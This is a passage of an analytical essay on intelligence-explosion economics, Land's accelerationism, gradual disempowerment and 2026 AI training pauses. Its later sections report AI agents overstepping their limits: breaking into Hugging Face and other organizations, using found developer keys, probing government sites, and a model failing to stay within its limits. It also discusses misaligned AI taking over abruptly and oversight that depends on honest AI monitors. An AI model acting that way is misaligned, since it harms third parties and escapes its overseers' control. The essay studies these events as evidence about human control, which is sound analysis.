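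Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of 2023 training runs. In the revised version of their paper, they account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, down from the nearly 7,000-fold quoted earlier from the previous version. Switching to transformers contributed 352-fold, and using more training data relative to model size, a correction researchers made in 2022, contributed 3.7-fold. Both gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

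Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore be steady growth in compute, which makes a few old ideas more valuable every year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example. Suppose a company discovers nothing new but keeps training larger models of one design, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

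*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the threefold figure, uses data on 103 transformers and 127 other models to estimate that the transformer was equivalent to about a sevenfold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, that is 20 percent of all algorithmic gains over nine years, much less than the 72 percent in the work of Gundlach and colleagues. But the earlier study notes that its figure may be too low if the transformer made it possible to use larger amounts of compute productively, which is close to what the later experiments found.

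Freezing the stock of chips would stop the transformer from becoming more valuable, but anyone who invented its successor could run it on existing chips at once. Algorithmic progress would therefore not necessarily fall by 88 percent. How much would survive depends on how often researchers make discoveries as large as the transformer, and there are few past examples to count.

Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate a very long way from these experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to training runs that used many thousands of times more compute. They left out reasoning models and everything else after 2023.

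Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms worked best at large scale but suggest a different explanation. AI companies expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with less. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for those instead, as university laboratories already do. In that case, measurements from a period of rapid spending would make the intelligence-explosion account look weaker than it is.

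An improvement in algorithms doesn't make AI models better until someone trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this step to its model of AI progress in August 2026, and its estimated probability of a very fast takeoff fell.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

In an intelligence explosion on fixed chips, the supply of AI researchers rises while the compute for their experiments doesn't. Whether such an explosion can happen depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Economists use the same measure for workers and machines. A company with many more researchers might choose its experiments better and run fewer of them, or it might have more good ideas than it has the compute to test.

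Whitfill and Wu work out what a lasting explosion would require in each case. As before, λ measures how much more progress extra research effort brings, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The share γ is the weight of compute in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| σ above one | λ > β |
| σ equal to one | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
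| σ below one | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The first condition is the one Ord derived for AI researchers that need no experiments. The last is very demanding because it requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. If they did, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, they used the change in prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. In a company that keeps its costs down,

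ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2.6 uses about six times as much compute per employee, while a company with a σ of zero changes nothing.

Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, one for each company and year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff numbers come from a business database and training compute from Epoch AI. They found some wages in financial statements and estimated the rest from job advertisements and similar sources. They used the cost of renting chips as the price of compute.

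The slope is 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy substitutes. But this estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful every year. As models grow, experiments may need more compute to be informative about the newest ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments near the size of the company's latest models instead of raw compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive even as compute got cheaper, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

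The same 27 observations support an intelligence explosion or rule it out, depending on what we assume researchers need compute for. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which assumption is right.

Both estimates have weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result as long as it stays the same. But a constant fraction also means that the number of near-frontier experiments, which is what the second version is about, never changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

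The first estimate depends heavily on the data and on how the price of compute is measured. Using only data from 2020 onward lowers it to 1.49, and using a different measure of the price lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but the conditions for an explosion are completely different when the estimate is below one. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and it hardly supports a stronger conclusion.

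A more direct approach is to spend money on AI agents that do research and see what they produce. METR did this in July 2026, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that human contributors spent about 2,500 dollars for each 1 percent of speed gained. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task, but it is the opposite of what an intelligence explosion requires, because the agents almost stopped finding improvements while people continued to find them.

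### Revenue that pays for the next model

You and Bye follow AI revenue closely partly because of the training loop inside AI companies, in which revenue from a better model pays for more compute to train the next one. The strength of this loop is how much capability responds to compute, multiplied by how much revenue responds to capability.

The first is the 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, so 1 percent more training compute adds 0.065 ECI points. For the second, the AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Neither source combines the two, but the arithmetic is short:

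6.5 × ln(10) / 15 = 6.5 × 0.154 ≈ 1.0

At face value, 1 percent more training compute brings 1 percent more revenue, an elasticity of one. If companies always spend the same share of revenue on compute, this is the Y = AK case, in which reinvestment sustains a constant growth rate without better algorithms. Such growth would come almost entirely from capital feedback, though within a single industry.

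Other revenue figures give a somewhat weaker loop. The calculations for OpenAI and Anthropic use Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year.

| Revenue | Growth | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company, all years | tenfold per 15 ECI points | 1.0 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined, 2025 | 4.7-fold a year | 0.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined, 2026 to August | 7.5-fold a year | 0.9 |

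All three figures describe how revenue and capability have moved together, but the loop depends on how much a company's revenue would change if its model were one point better and nothing else were different. There are several reasons to think this effect is smaller.

Revenue grows partly because people take time to adopt existing models, so You and Bye expect that it would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. The trend includes that growth as if it came from the newest models. The AI Futures Project says its curve also leaves out changes in profit margins and in how much compute companies set aside for customers. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects a slowdown soon, so its median estimate of current growth is only five- to sevenfold.

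Competition also inflates the figure for a single company. When Anthropic releases a better model, some of its new revenue comes from OpenAI's customers. Anthropic can then buy more chips and OpenAI fewer, so the industry's total spending on chips rises less than Anthropic's accounts alone suggest.

In the table, ECI rose at about the same rate in 2025 and 2026, but revenue growth went from 4.7-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so something other than the number of points gained must have caused the acceleration. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for everyday work in late 2025, much as ChatGPT turned an earlier niche product into a popular one. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after that launch and then only threefold the following year.

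The steady rise of ECI is another reason to doubt a revenue loop of 1.0. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the AI research loop is a little under 0.6. Adding a revenue loop of 1.0 brings the sum to about 1.6, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, even without counting the revenue that pays for experiments. If that sum were right, ECI should have gained more points each year than the year before. Delays could hide some of the effect, since companies need time to turn revenue into working data centers. But a true revenue loop well below 1.0 would be a simpler explanation for the steady trend.

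The same loop through the whole economy is hundreds of times weaker. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over three years. At the present rate, ECI would rise by 42 points in that time. Each point would then add about 0.02 percent to output, and the loop's strength would be

6.5 × 0.00019 ≈ 0.001

A second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Generative AI revenue equals a little less than 0.2 percent of world output. Even if that revenue rises in proportion to compute and all of the increase is new output, 1 percent more compute raises world output by less than 0.002 percent.

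By the second calculation, the loop through the whole economy would have a strength of up to 0.1 if AI revenue reached a tenth of world output, and up to 0.5 if it reached half. You and Bye point out that AI revenue would match the current size of the world economy in about six years if it kept tripling, though they don't regard this as a reasonable forecast. Until AI is a large part of the economy, an AI company can grow mainly by taking a larger share of existing spending. Eventually either total output has to grow faster or revenue growth has to slow.

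### Laboratories with fewer chips

Some AI developers have much less compute than others, so comparing them is a rough substitute for an experiment that holds the supply of chips fixed. The developers with less compute should fall behind in proportion to their shortage if compute matters most, and keep pace if good research can easily make up for it.

The AI Futures Project finds that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones on ECI. It thinks 12 percent is still a reasonable estimate of China's share of AI compute, while admitting that it doesn't have a great sense of the real figure. At 14 points a year, seven months is about 8 points. If the best Chinese model had 12 percent as much training compute as the best American one, which a national share can't establish, the response of 6.5 would predict a gap of

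6.5 × ln(1/0.12) ≈ 14 points

Chinese companies do better than their compute would suggest. One would expect a gap of 8 points if they had about 28 percent as much compute.

Copying explains that at least as well as research replacing compute does. Chinese developers can read published research, study American products and train on the answers of American models. A follower needs less compute than a leader because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. If every company had as few chips as the Chinese developers do, there might be no leader to copy. The seven months may therefore measure how fast ideas spread more than how fast anyone could discover them with little compute.

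Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad. They have an unusually strong reason to look for efficient algorithms, so they are a poor guide to what American companies would do in their first year without new chips, though they may be a better guide to the fifth year.

University groups have far less compute than companies, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that they have also gained much less from better algorithms. For training runs as small as 10^16 operations, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would have given a 32-fold increase in ten years. The same published ideas made training thousands of times more efficient for the companies with the largest budgets.

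How the gap in ECI points between the leading American company and its Chinese rivals changes over time would be more informative than how large it is. If the American company began an intelligence explosion and kept its methods secret, it should pull away even while the ratio of their compute stayed constant. If progress follows investment, the gap should remain stable until that ratio changes. A lead that grew for several years would be hard to explain by capital feedback alone if the leader's share of chips didn't grow too.

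Local opposition to data centers could give a cleaner comparison, because it has little to do with how well a company's research is going. Opponents stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But so far, a company that loses one site can usually build on another.

### Interest rates and what investors expect

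Bond markets combine the opinions of many more people than spending on chips, which reflects the opinions of a few companies and their backers. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used bond markets to test whether investors expected transformative AI soon, arguing that if they did, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would already be high.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. They would rather spend today, and borrowers have to offer them more to change their minds. People who expect AI to kill everyone have even less reason to save. Both a very good and a very bad outcome should therefore push rates up. The standard formula is

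r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the real interest rate, g the expected growth of consumption, and θ a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Impatience and the yearly risk of extinction both go into ρ.

If ρ is 1 percent, θ is one and growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30 percent in twenty years, a thirty-year bond would yield about 12 percent a year, the average of twenty years at 3 percent and ten at 31 percent. Real yields on long-term bonds have been far below that. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

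The argument is good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of an explosion, but it does little to rule out that they give it a smaller chance. In the same example, a 10 percent chance of the jump raises the thirty-year yield only from 3.0 to 3.3 percent, because bond prices depend mostly on the futures in which money is still worth having. Even a 50 percent chance raises it only to 5.1 percent. For comparison, the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than three percentage points between 2021 and 2023, mostly because the central bank was fighting inflation. Investors could therefore give an explosion a 10 percent chance without anyone being able to tell from bond yields.

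Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to avoid this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying changes in US bond yields, instead of their levels, around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors more confident of explosive growth. In a simple version of the model above, the fall means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

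Other explanations are possible. Investors react only to the part of a release that surprises them, so a good model that fell short of the rumors could lower yields. Workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would lower rates even if they expected the economy to boom. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks. The study ends before the surge in AI revenue, so it doesn't show what investors think now. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab more recently rated real interest rates as mild evidence, but heavy borrowing to build data centers could raise those rates even if no one expected an explosion.

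Neither approach can tell the three accounts apart, because the formula uses the same g whatever causes the growth. Interest rates could still help with timing. If thirty-year real yields rose by several percentage points while inflation, government deficits and corporate borrowing stayed about the same, investors would probably have started to expect much faster growth or a much shorter future.

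## Whether human purposes keep steering the loop

Growth rates, wages and chip purchases can't test Land's claim that capital will go on growing after it has stopped serving anyone. An economy that doubles every two years could be doing what its people want or ignoring them, and the growth figures would be the same. We need to define steering before looking for evidence of it.

### What it means to steer

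Human purposes steer a loop if a change in what people want would change what the loop produces, how fast it does so, or whether it continues. A driver on a straight road may not turn the wheel for an hour, but she is still steering, because the car would turn if she wanted it to. A child in the back seat who constantly turns a toy wheel is not steering, because the toy has no effect on the car.

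People can work inside a loop, own it or benefit from it without steering it. Suppose the members of a pension fund never choose its investments, and its managers buy shares in every large company in proportion to the company's size. The members own the assets and will live on the returns, and many of them work for the companies. If they all came to hate data centers and the managers kept buying the same shares, the members would not be steering where the money goes.

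A different wish gives a different result. If the members decided to enjoy their money now and worry less about old age, they would contribute less and the fund would shrink. So they do steer how much it invests. They could also vote out the trustees or campaign for a new law, but that takes years. It therefore makes sense to treat steering as a matter of degree, measured over a fixed period:

steering strength = change in what the loop does / change in what people want it to do

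Say the members want to move 10 percent of the fund out of data centers. If the managers move nothing in the first year, the strength over one year is zero. If new trustees have moved 4 percent after five years, the strength over five years is 0.4.

The formula doesn't specify whose wants count. A founder who controls his company may have a strength near one while everyone else has a strength near zero. In that case a person is steering the loop, but humanity as a whole hardly is. A loop can also shape what people want. If an AI company's products persuade people to want more AI, and the company then supplies it, production has followed people's wants, but the company caused those wants. So the test works only for changes in wants that begin outside the loop.

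### Land's argument, premise by premise

Land doesn't number his premises, but "Teleoplexy" and *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* support this reconstruction:

1. Competition selects whatever expands capital.
2. Expansion favors intelligence.
3. Human ends survive only while they are useful to the expansion.
4. The faster the process runs, the less time people have to intervene.

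The first premise rests on the reinvestment circuit described at the start, in which firms that put their profits into better equipment outgrow firms that don't. In Urbanomic's excerpt from *Teleoplexy*, Land adds that technology and economics are barely distinct once this process is under way, since a better machine and a better investment are usually the same thing. He goes further in the other essay, writing that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must "by essence" be capital. This makes the premise true by definition and therefore uninformative, because even a government laboratory that speeds up growth would count as capital.

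Bitcoin is his example of a loop that needs no planner. In a passage that 421's *Nick Land* quotes, he observes that people who exploit Bitcoin's economic opportunities automatically reinforce its technical operation. The people who run its computers to earn coins keep the network secure whether or not they care about it. But Bitcoin passes the test for steering, because the loop still depends on what people want. If people stopped wanting bitcoins, the price would collapse and the owners would switch off their computers.

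For the second premise, Land looks to financial markets. *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, a commentary on the essay, explains his view that estimates of future value come to direct what people build now. People who estimate better then earn more, which rewards calculation and prediction. The AI boom fits this quite well, since investors are paying for earnings they expect years from now. But this observation about markets shows only that firms profit from better predictions, which is far from showing that capital becomes an intelligence that improves itself for its own sake.

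The third premise is that human purposes do not control the process. Land writes that it "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master." The reasoning seems to be that serving human ends uses resources, so a process that stops serving them grows faster.

Selection against human ends works slowly at ordinary rates of return. Suppose two investment funds of equal size each earn 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on human ends and grows by 9 percent. After 50 years, the first fund holds only 61 percent of their combined wealth, and it needs about 500 years to reach 99 percent. If both funds earned 100 percent a year, it would need about 90 years. The selection becomes urgent only if growth is already explosive, or if serving people takes far more than a tenth of earnings.

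Politics could damp the process, as a thermostat does, but deliberation takes time. The last premise is Land's claim that the time available is shrinking, until events "increasingly just happen." This is the easiest of the four premises to check, because we can compare how fast something goes wrong with how long people take to notice and stop it.

### Objections to Land

Many economists would reply that even production for the distant future already serves consumers. In *Human Action*, Ludwig von Mises argued that consumer demand also determines how far ahead producers provide. Even Böhm-Bawerk, from whom Land takes his account of saving, thought that longer production methods are worthwhile because they yield more or better consumer goods later, as Murray Rothbard notes in *Man, Economy, and State*. For example, a fisherman who spends a week making a net goes hungry that week so that he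 can catch more fish afterward.

Land's side can cite Marx, who called the capitalist a "mere functionary of capital" (quoted in Tabor's *Karl Marx's Theory of Capital*). The owner of a firm may prefer fish to nets, but if his rivals keep building nets, he has to build them too. This reply is only partly convincing, because somebody still has to buy the fish. The better reply is that people's wants affect production only when they have money to spend, so people who lose their wages and own no shares stop influencing what is produced.

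Owners and governments can also redirect capital deliberately. An owner can give her fortune away, and a state can tax, ration or forbid. Land doesn't deny this. In *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, roselyddon quotes Land's early book on Georges Bataille, where Land says capitalism has never existed "as an achieved system" because political intervention has always restrained competition. The commentary on "Teleoplexy" lists states, intelligence agencies, corporations and large cities among the things Land thinks could hold the process back.

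So by his own account, human purposes have been steering to some degree all along. He must therefore be predicting that they will stop steering in the future, presumably because states also compete and those that restrain capital fall behind. This argument wouldn't apply to a world government, or to a treaty its members could enforce, because neither would have rivals. Such a government may never exist, but the selection argument doesn't show that it won't.

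Another objection is that selection can produce results without having a purpose. Natural selection gave birds wings without aiming at flight, and competition could likewise produce endless growth that no person or process is aiming at. Land could stop describing the process as having ends and still keep most of his conclusion, since people could lose control to a process that has no aims. But he would have to give up the "teleological identity" of capitalism and AI.

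The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a related reason to doubt that intelligence pushes human ends aside. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, so capital could become much smarter and still serve people. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent defense of Land, accepts that reason alone can't determine a mind's goals but says that competition can favor some goals over others. On this view, systems that value intelligence and keeping their options open should outlast those that value something else.

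That may be true, but a system whose goal is curing diseases also has reason to become smarter and gather resources. It falls behind only by what it spends on the cures. As with the two funds, the disadvantage could be small enough to take centuries to matter, and a government could offset it with a modest tax on everyone else.

In *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, Tuomas (2022) says he can't dismiss Land's idea of capital separating from people as pure fantasy, because automation is real and machines often work more efficiently than we do. But he thinks Land is so enthusiastic about acceleration that he overlooks its harms, especially the climate crisis. Growth that destroys its own physical basis would end before capital could separate from people.

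The most damaging charge is that the thesis fits any outcome. A defender can interpret AI regulation as governments inhibiting the process, and a lack of regulation as the process winning. In 1994 Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. More than thirty years later, a defender can still say that the near future hasn't arrived. The philosophy site Triple Ampersand (2025) complains that a philosophical view has to be open to revision instead of "laundering its commitments into destiny".

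Defining steering this way makes Land's claim testable. If he is right, steering strength should fall from decade to decade, and costly restraints on capital should become rarer and end sooner. A strict limit that lasted for decades without growth moving elsewhere would be evidence against his claim.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a conclusion close to Land's from much more ordinary premises. Their argument doesn't require capital to have ends, AI systems to plot against anyone, or capabilities to jump. It goes roughly like this:

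1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the second reason and weakens the first.
4. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it anyway, and those who refuse lose ground.
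5. People who lose influence over one system are less able to defend their influence over the others.

A state funded by income tax, for example, needs citizens who are healthy, educated and employed, and who mostly pay without being forced. It needs them much less if its revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they depended on their citizens for labor, money and soldiers.

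Oil states are an imperfect test of this. Norway and Saudi Arabia both earn a great deal from oil, but only Norway is a democracy, and it was one before it found the oil. Needing taxpayers less doesn't seem to destroy an established democracy by itself. But Norway still needs people to run almost everything, and in this scenario no country would.

Expectations can also speed up the process. A student who expects AI to translate everything soon has little reason to learn Japanese, and the resulting shortage of translators gives companies more reason to switch to AI. People might not object for a long time, because they could be getting richer. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages shouldn't reassure us much. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence. In the harsher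 one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

The argument is strongest on how people's protection depends on their usefulness. A worker who can strike has some power to steer the system, while someone the system feeds only because he is useful merely benefits from it, like the cattle on an industrial farm to which Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case. Both lose their protection if they stop being useful. The argument is weaker on how complete the loss would be, since shareholders who do no work can still dismiss a chief executive, and pensioners can still vote.

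The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, technology is the actor in them, and society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, reinterpreted them and sometimes refused them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

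Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology, as depositors do when a rumor of bankruptcy causes a real bank run. He therefore expects a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society behaves. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could set it off before the technology arrives.

He is right that the missing opposition makes the scenario look smoother than history usually is. But people could resist and still lose. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture through which people might resist. Expectations can also speed things up, as they do for the student of Japanese.

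A different objection is that if everyone had a trustworthy AI adviser, the advisers could warn people that they were losing influence. Such warnings would help people coordinate only if they had some way to hold one another to an agreement. A worker can't protect her job just by knowing that it's in danger, and a company whose adviser foresees the whole process may still have to automate because its competitors do.

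### Sudden loss, or no prediction at all

The intelligence-explosion account implies that people lose control abruptly, if they lose it at all. AI systems whose goals differ from ours might behave well until they were capable enough to take over, then act quickly. If AI systems keep following instructions instead, whoever gives those instructions could have more control than anyone in history. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile allows for both outcomes.

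The hyperbolic-growth account is silent. Its equations contain output, people and ideas, but nothing about what the ideas are for.

Three measures could help separate a gradual loss from a sudden one.

| Measure | If steering fades gradually | If people lose control abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output that households consume | probably falls for years | normal until the break |
| Who decides research and investment priorities | human decisions make less and less difference | people decide until the break |
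| Whether those in charge can stop at a commercial cost | stops become rarer and shorter | stops work until one fails |

The last column is worrying because we would see reassuring results on all three measures shortly before an abrupt loss of control. Such results can be evidence against Land's account and gradual disempowerment, but they are hardly any evidence against a sudden takeover.

### Consumption against reinvestment

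If capital grows for its own sake, a growing share of output should go into machines rather than to people. Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at about 70 percent of output, a fairly stable share. The AI boom is still too small to change that share much, since even the largest companies' investment plans come to only about 2 percent of the US economy.

A fall in the share wouldn't be enough to show that steering had weakened, because people may invest now in order to consume more later. The question is whether the later consumption ever comes. In Solow's model with a fixed number of workers and fixed technology, the economy settles where investment just replaces worn-out capital, sY = δK. Setting A and L to one then gives

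long-run consumption = (1 − s) × (s/δ)^(α/(1−α))

which is greatest when s equals α. Up to that point, investing more eventually gives people more to consume. Beyond it, they give up consumption and never get it back. If α is 0.3 and people raise the invested share from 30 to 50 percent, output ends up 24 percent higher but consumption 11 percent lower, permanently. An economy that stayed in that position would be a fairly good picture of growing in order to grow.

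Because α is also capital's share of income in this model, we can check where a real economy stands. Capital pays out more than it absorbs as long as its income exceeds investment. If workers get about 60 percent of American income, as Kulveit and colleagues say, capital gets about 40 percent, or more by the business figures quoted earlier. Consumer spending is 70 percent of output, which, after allowing for imports, leaves about a third for government purchases and investment. Investment is therefore well below capital's income, so by this measure capital still serves people.

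But the measure can mislead in both directions. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth passes 30 percent a year with only a fifth of output saved, so an economy could grow explosively while households still consumed most of its output. Chinese households consume roughly two-fifths of their country's output, mainly because of how the government and the financial system treat savers, not because machines run the economy. Most importantly, the measure tracks how much people benefit from the economy rather than whether they steer it, so people who received generous payments from an economy they couldn't influence would score high on it.

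### Who sets the priorities

Counting the decisions people make doesn't show how much they steer the outcome. A manager who approves whatever an AI system recommends takes part in the decision, but the result might be the same if she wanted something different. We therefore can't tell how much steering is left from OpenAI's statement that its people still set its research priorities, or from Anthropic's report that AI leads about a quarter of its AI research work.

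To test whether a researcher's purposes steer an AI's ranking of 100 possible experiments, she can change the instruction. She could ask for the ten experiments that would earn the most money, then for the ten that would most improve safety. If the two goals call for different experiments but the list hardly changes, her purposes aren't steering the ranking. This is a better test than counting how often she overrules the system. If she always accepts the top ten, she may be approving them without scrutiny, or the system may be very good at finding what she wants.

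AI companies could run this test cheaply, but the evidence so far comes mostly from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That summer, other OpenAI agents collected information from US government websites in ways OpenAI called unexpected. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that some found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, but retrieved only public information. The research group Transluce says agents apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to break into one of the department's websites. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

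In these cases, the agents acted in ways nobody had directed. People failed to steer them in particular tasks, over hours or days. People still steered the loop, because they chose which models to build and could switch the agents off. If agents like these end up doing most of the research, failures to steer tasks could become hard to separate from failures to steer the loop.

### Stopping at a cost: OpenAI

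A company that stops because its customers have left is only following profit. A stop is better evidence that human purposes are steering the loop if it is expensive for whoever orders it, it lasts a while, and rivals don't take over the work.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said capabilities had accelerated significantly and that OpenAI had committed to step in when they outpaced its safety work. The company also moved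 resources toward safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), so it redirected some work as well as stopping some.

OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Still, the best models gain only roughly half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index in two weeks, at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the large run restarted on August 28, and six days later the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Press estimates of OpenAI's revenue rose steeply over the same weeks.

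The August pause shows that managers could halt training when they wanted to. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so against the company's interests. A company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so managers had a profit motive to pause as well as a safety one. Land could even call the pause maintenance, since avoiding scandal helps capital keep growing.

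The timing of the Hugging Face attack somewhat supports his premise about shrinking time. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. It relies on automated investigators to react that fast, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People can then stop the process in time only if the AI that watches it is honest with them.

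The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes it as the second in three months. This time the company set no end date, saying it would resume training its latest models only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

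An open-ended stop is stronger evidence than a two-week one, because nobody can say in advance how much the company will lose. OpenAI has also stopped twice, which counts slightly against Land, who would expect such stops to become rarer. But three months is far too short to show a trend, and needing to stop again so soon suggests that the first round of fixes didn't work.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. This decision had the clearest commercial cost, since OpenAI gave up sales. But few customers would want an agent that ignores their instructions, so consumer demand may have been steering the decision, as Mises would expect.

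### Stopping while rivals continue: Anthropic and the calls to slow down

Anthropic provides the best evidence for Land's premise about competition. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very nearly the mechanism Land describes, since a company that had publicly promised to stop concluded that it couldn't do so alone.

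Then in August, after its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post. So it could still pause after dropping the pledge. But the pause covered only part of its training, and OpenAI had slowed down at about the same time, so Anthropic gave up little ground to its closest rival.

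In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Evaluators can see what a company is doing but don't slow it down, so companies have promised to take only the least restrictive of the three steps on their own.

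How much weight the statements deserve depends on what companies would do if others did slow down. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two companies get 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race, and that a company that slows down alone gets 0. If a company that races alone gets 2, neither has a reason to break an agreement to slow down, because each gets 3 by keeping it, and they only need to trust each other to do so. If a company that races alone gets 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs enforcement. A public call to slow down is consistent with both cases, because a company that planned to break the agreement would also want its rivals to sign.

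Not every company joined the pauses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. In September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he said Meta had also delayed a model over safety concerns. If Meta gained customers and researchers while others paused, that would be the selection Land describes, but pauses of a few weeks are too short to show whether this happens.

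During these months, accidents and fear of worse ones produced resistance, and companies slowed down. Jedlička can take some encouragement from this, because it is the kind of feedback he finds missing from the gradual scenarios. But most of this feedback came from the companies themselves, which could reverse it as easily as they started it.

### Governments

Governments can stop a whole industry, so their responses matter more than any company's. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

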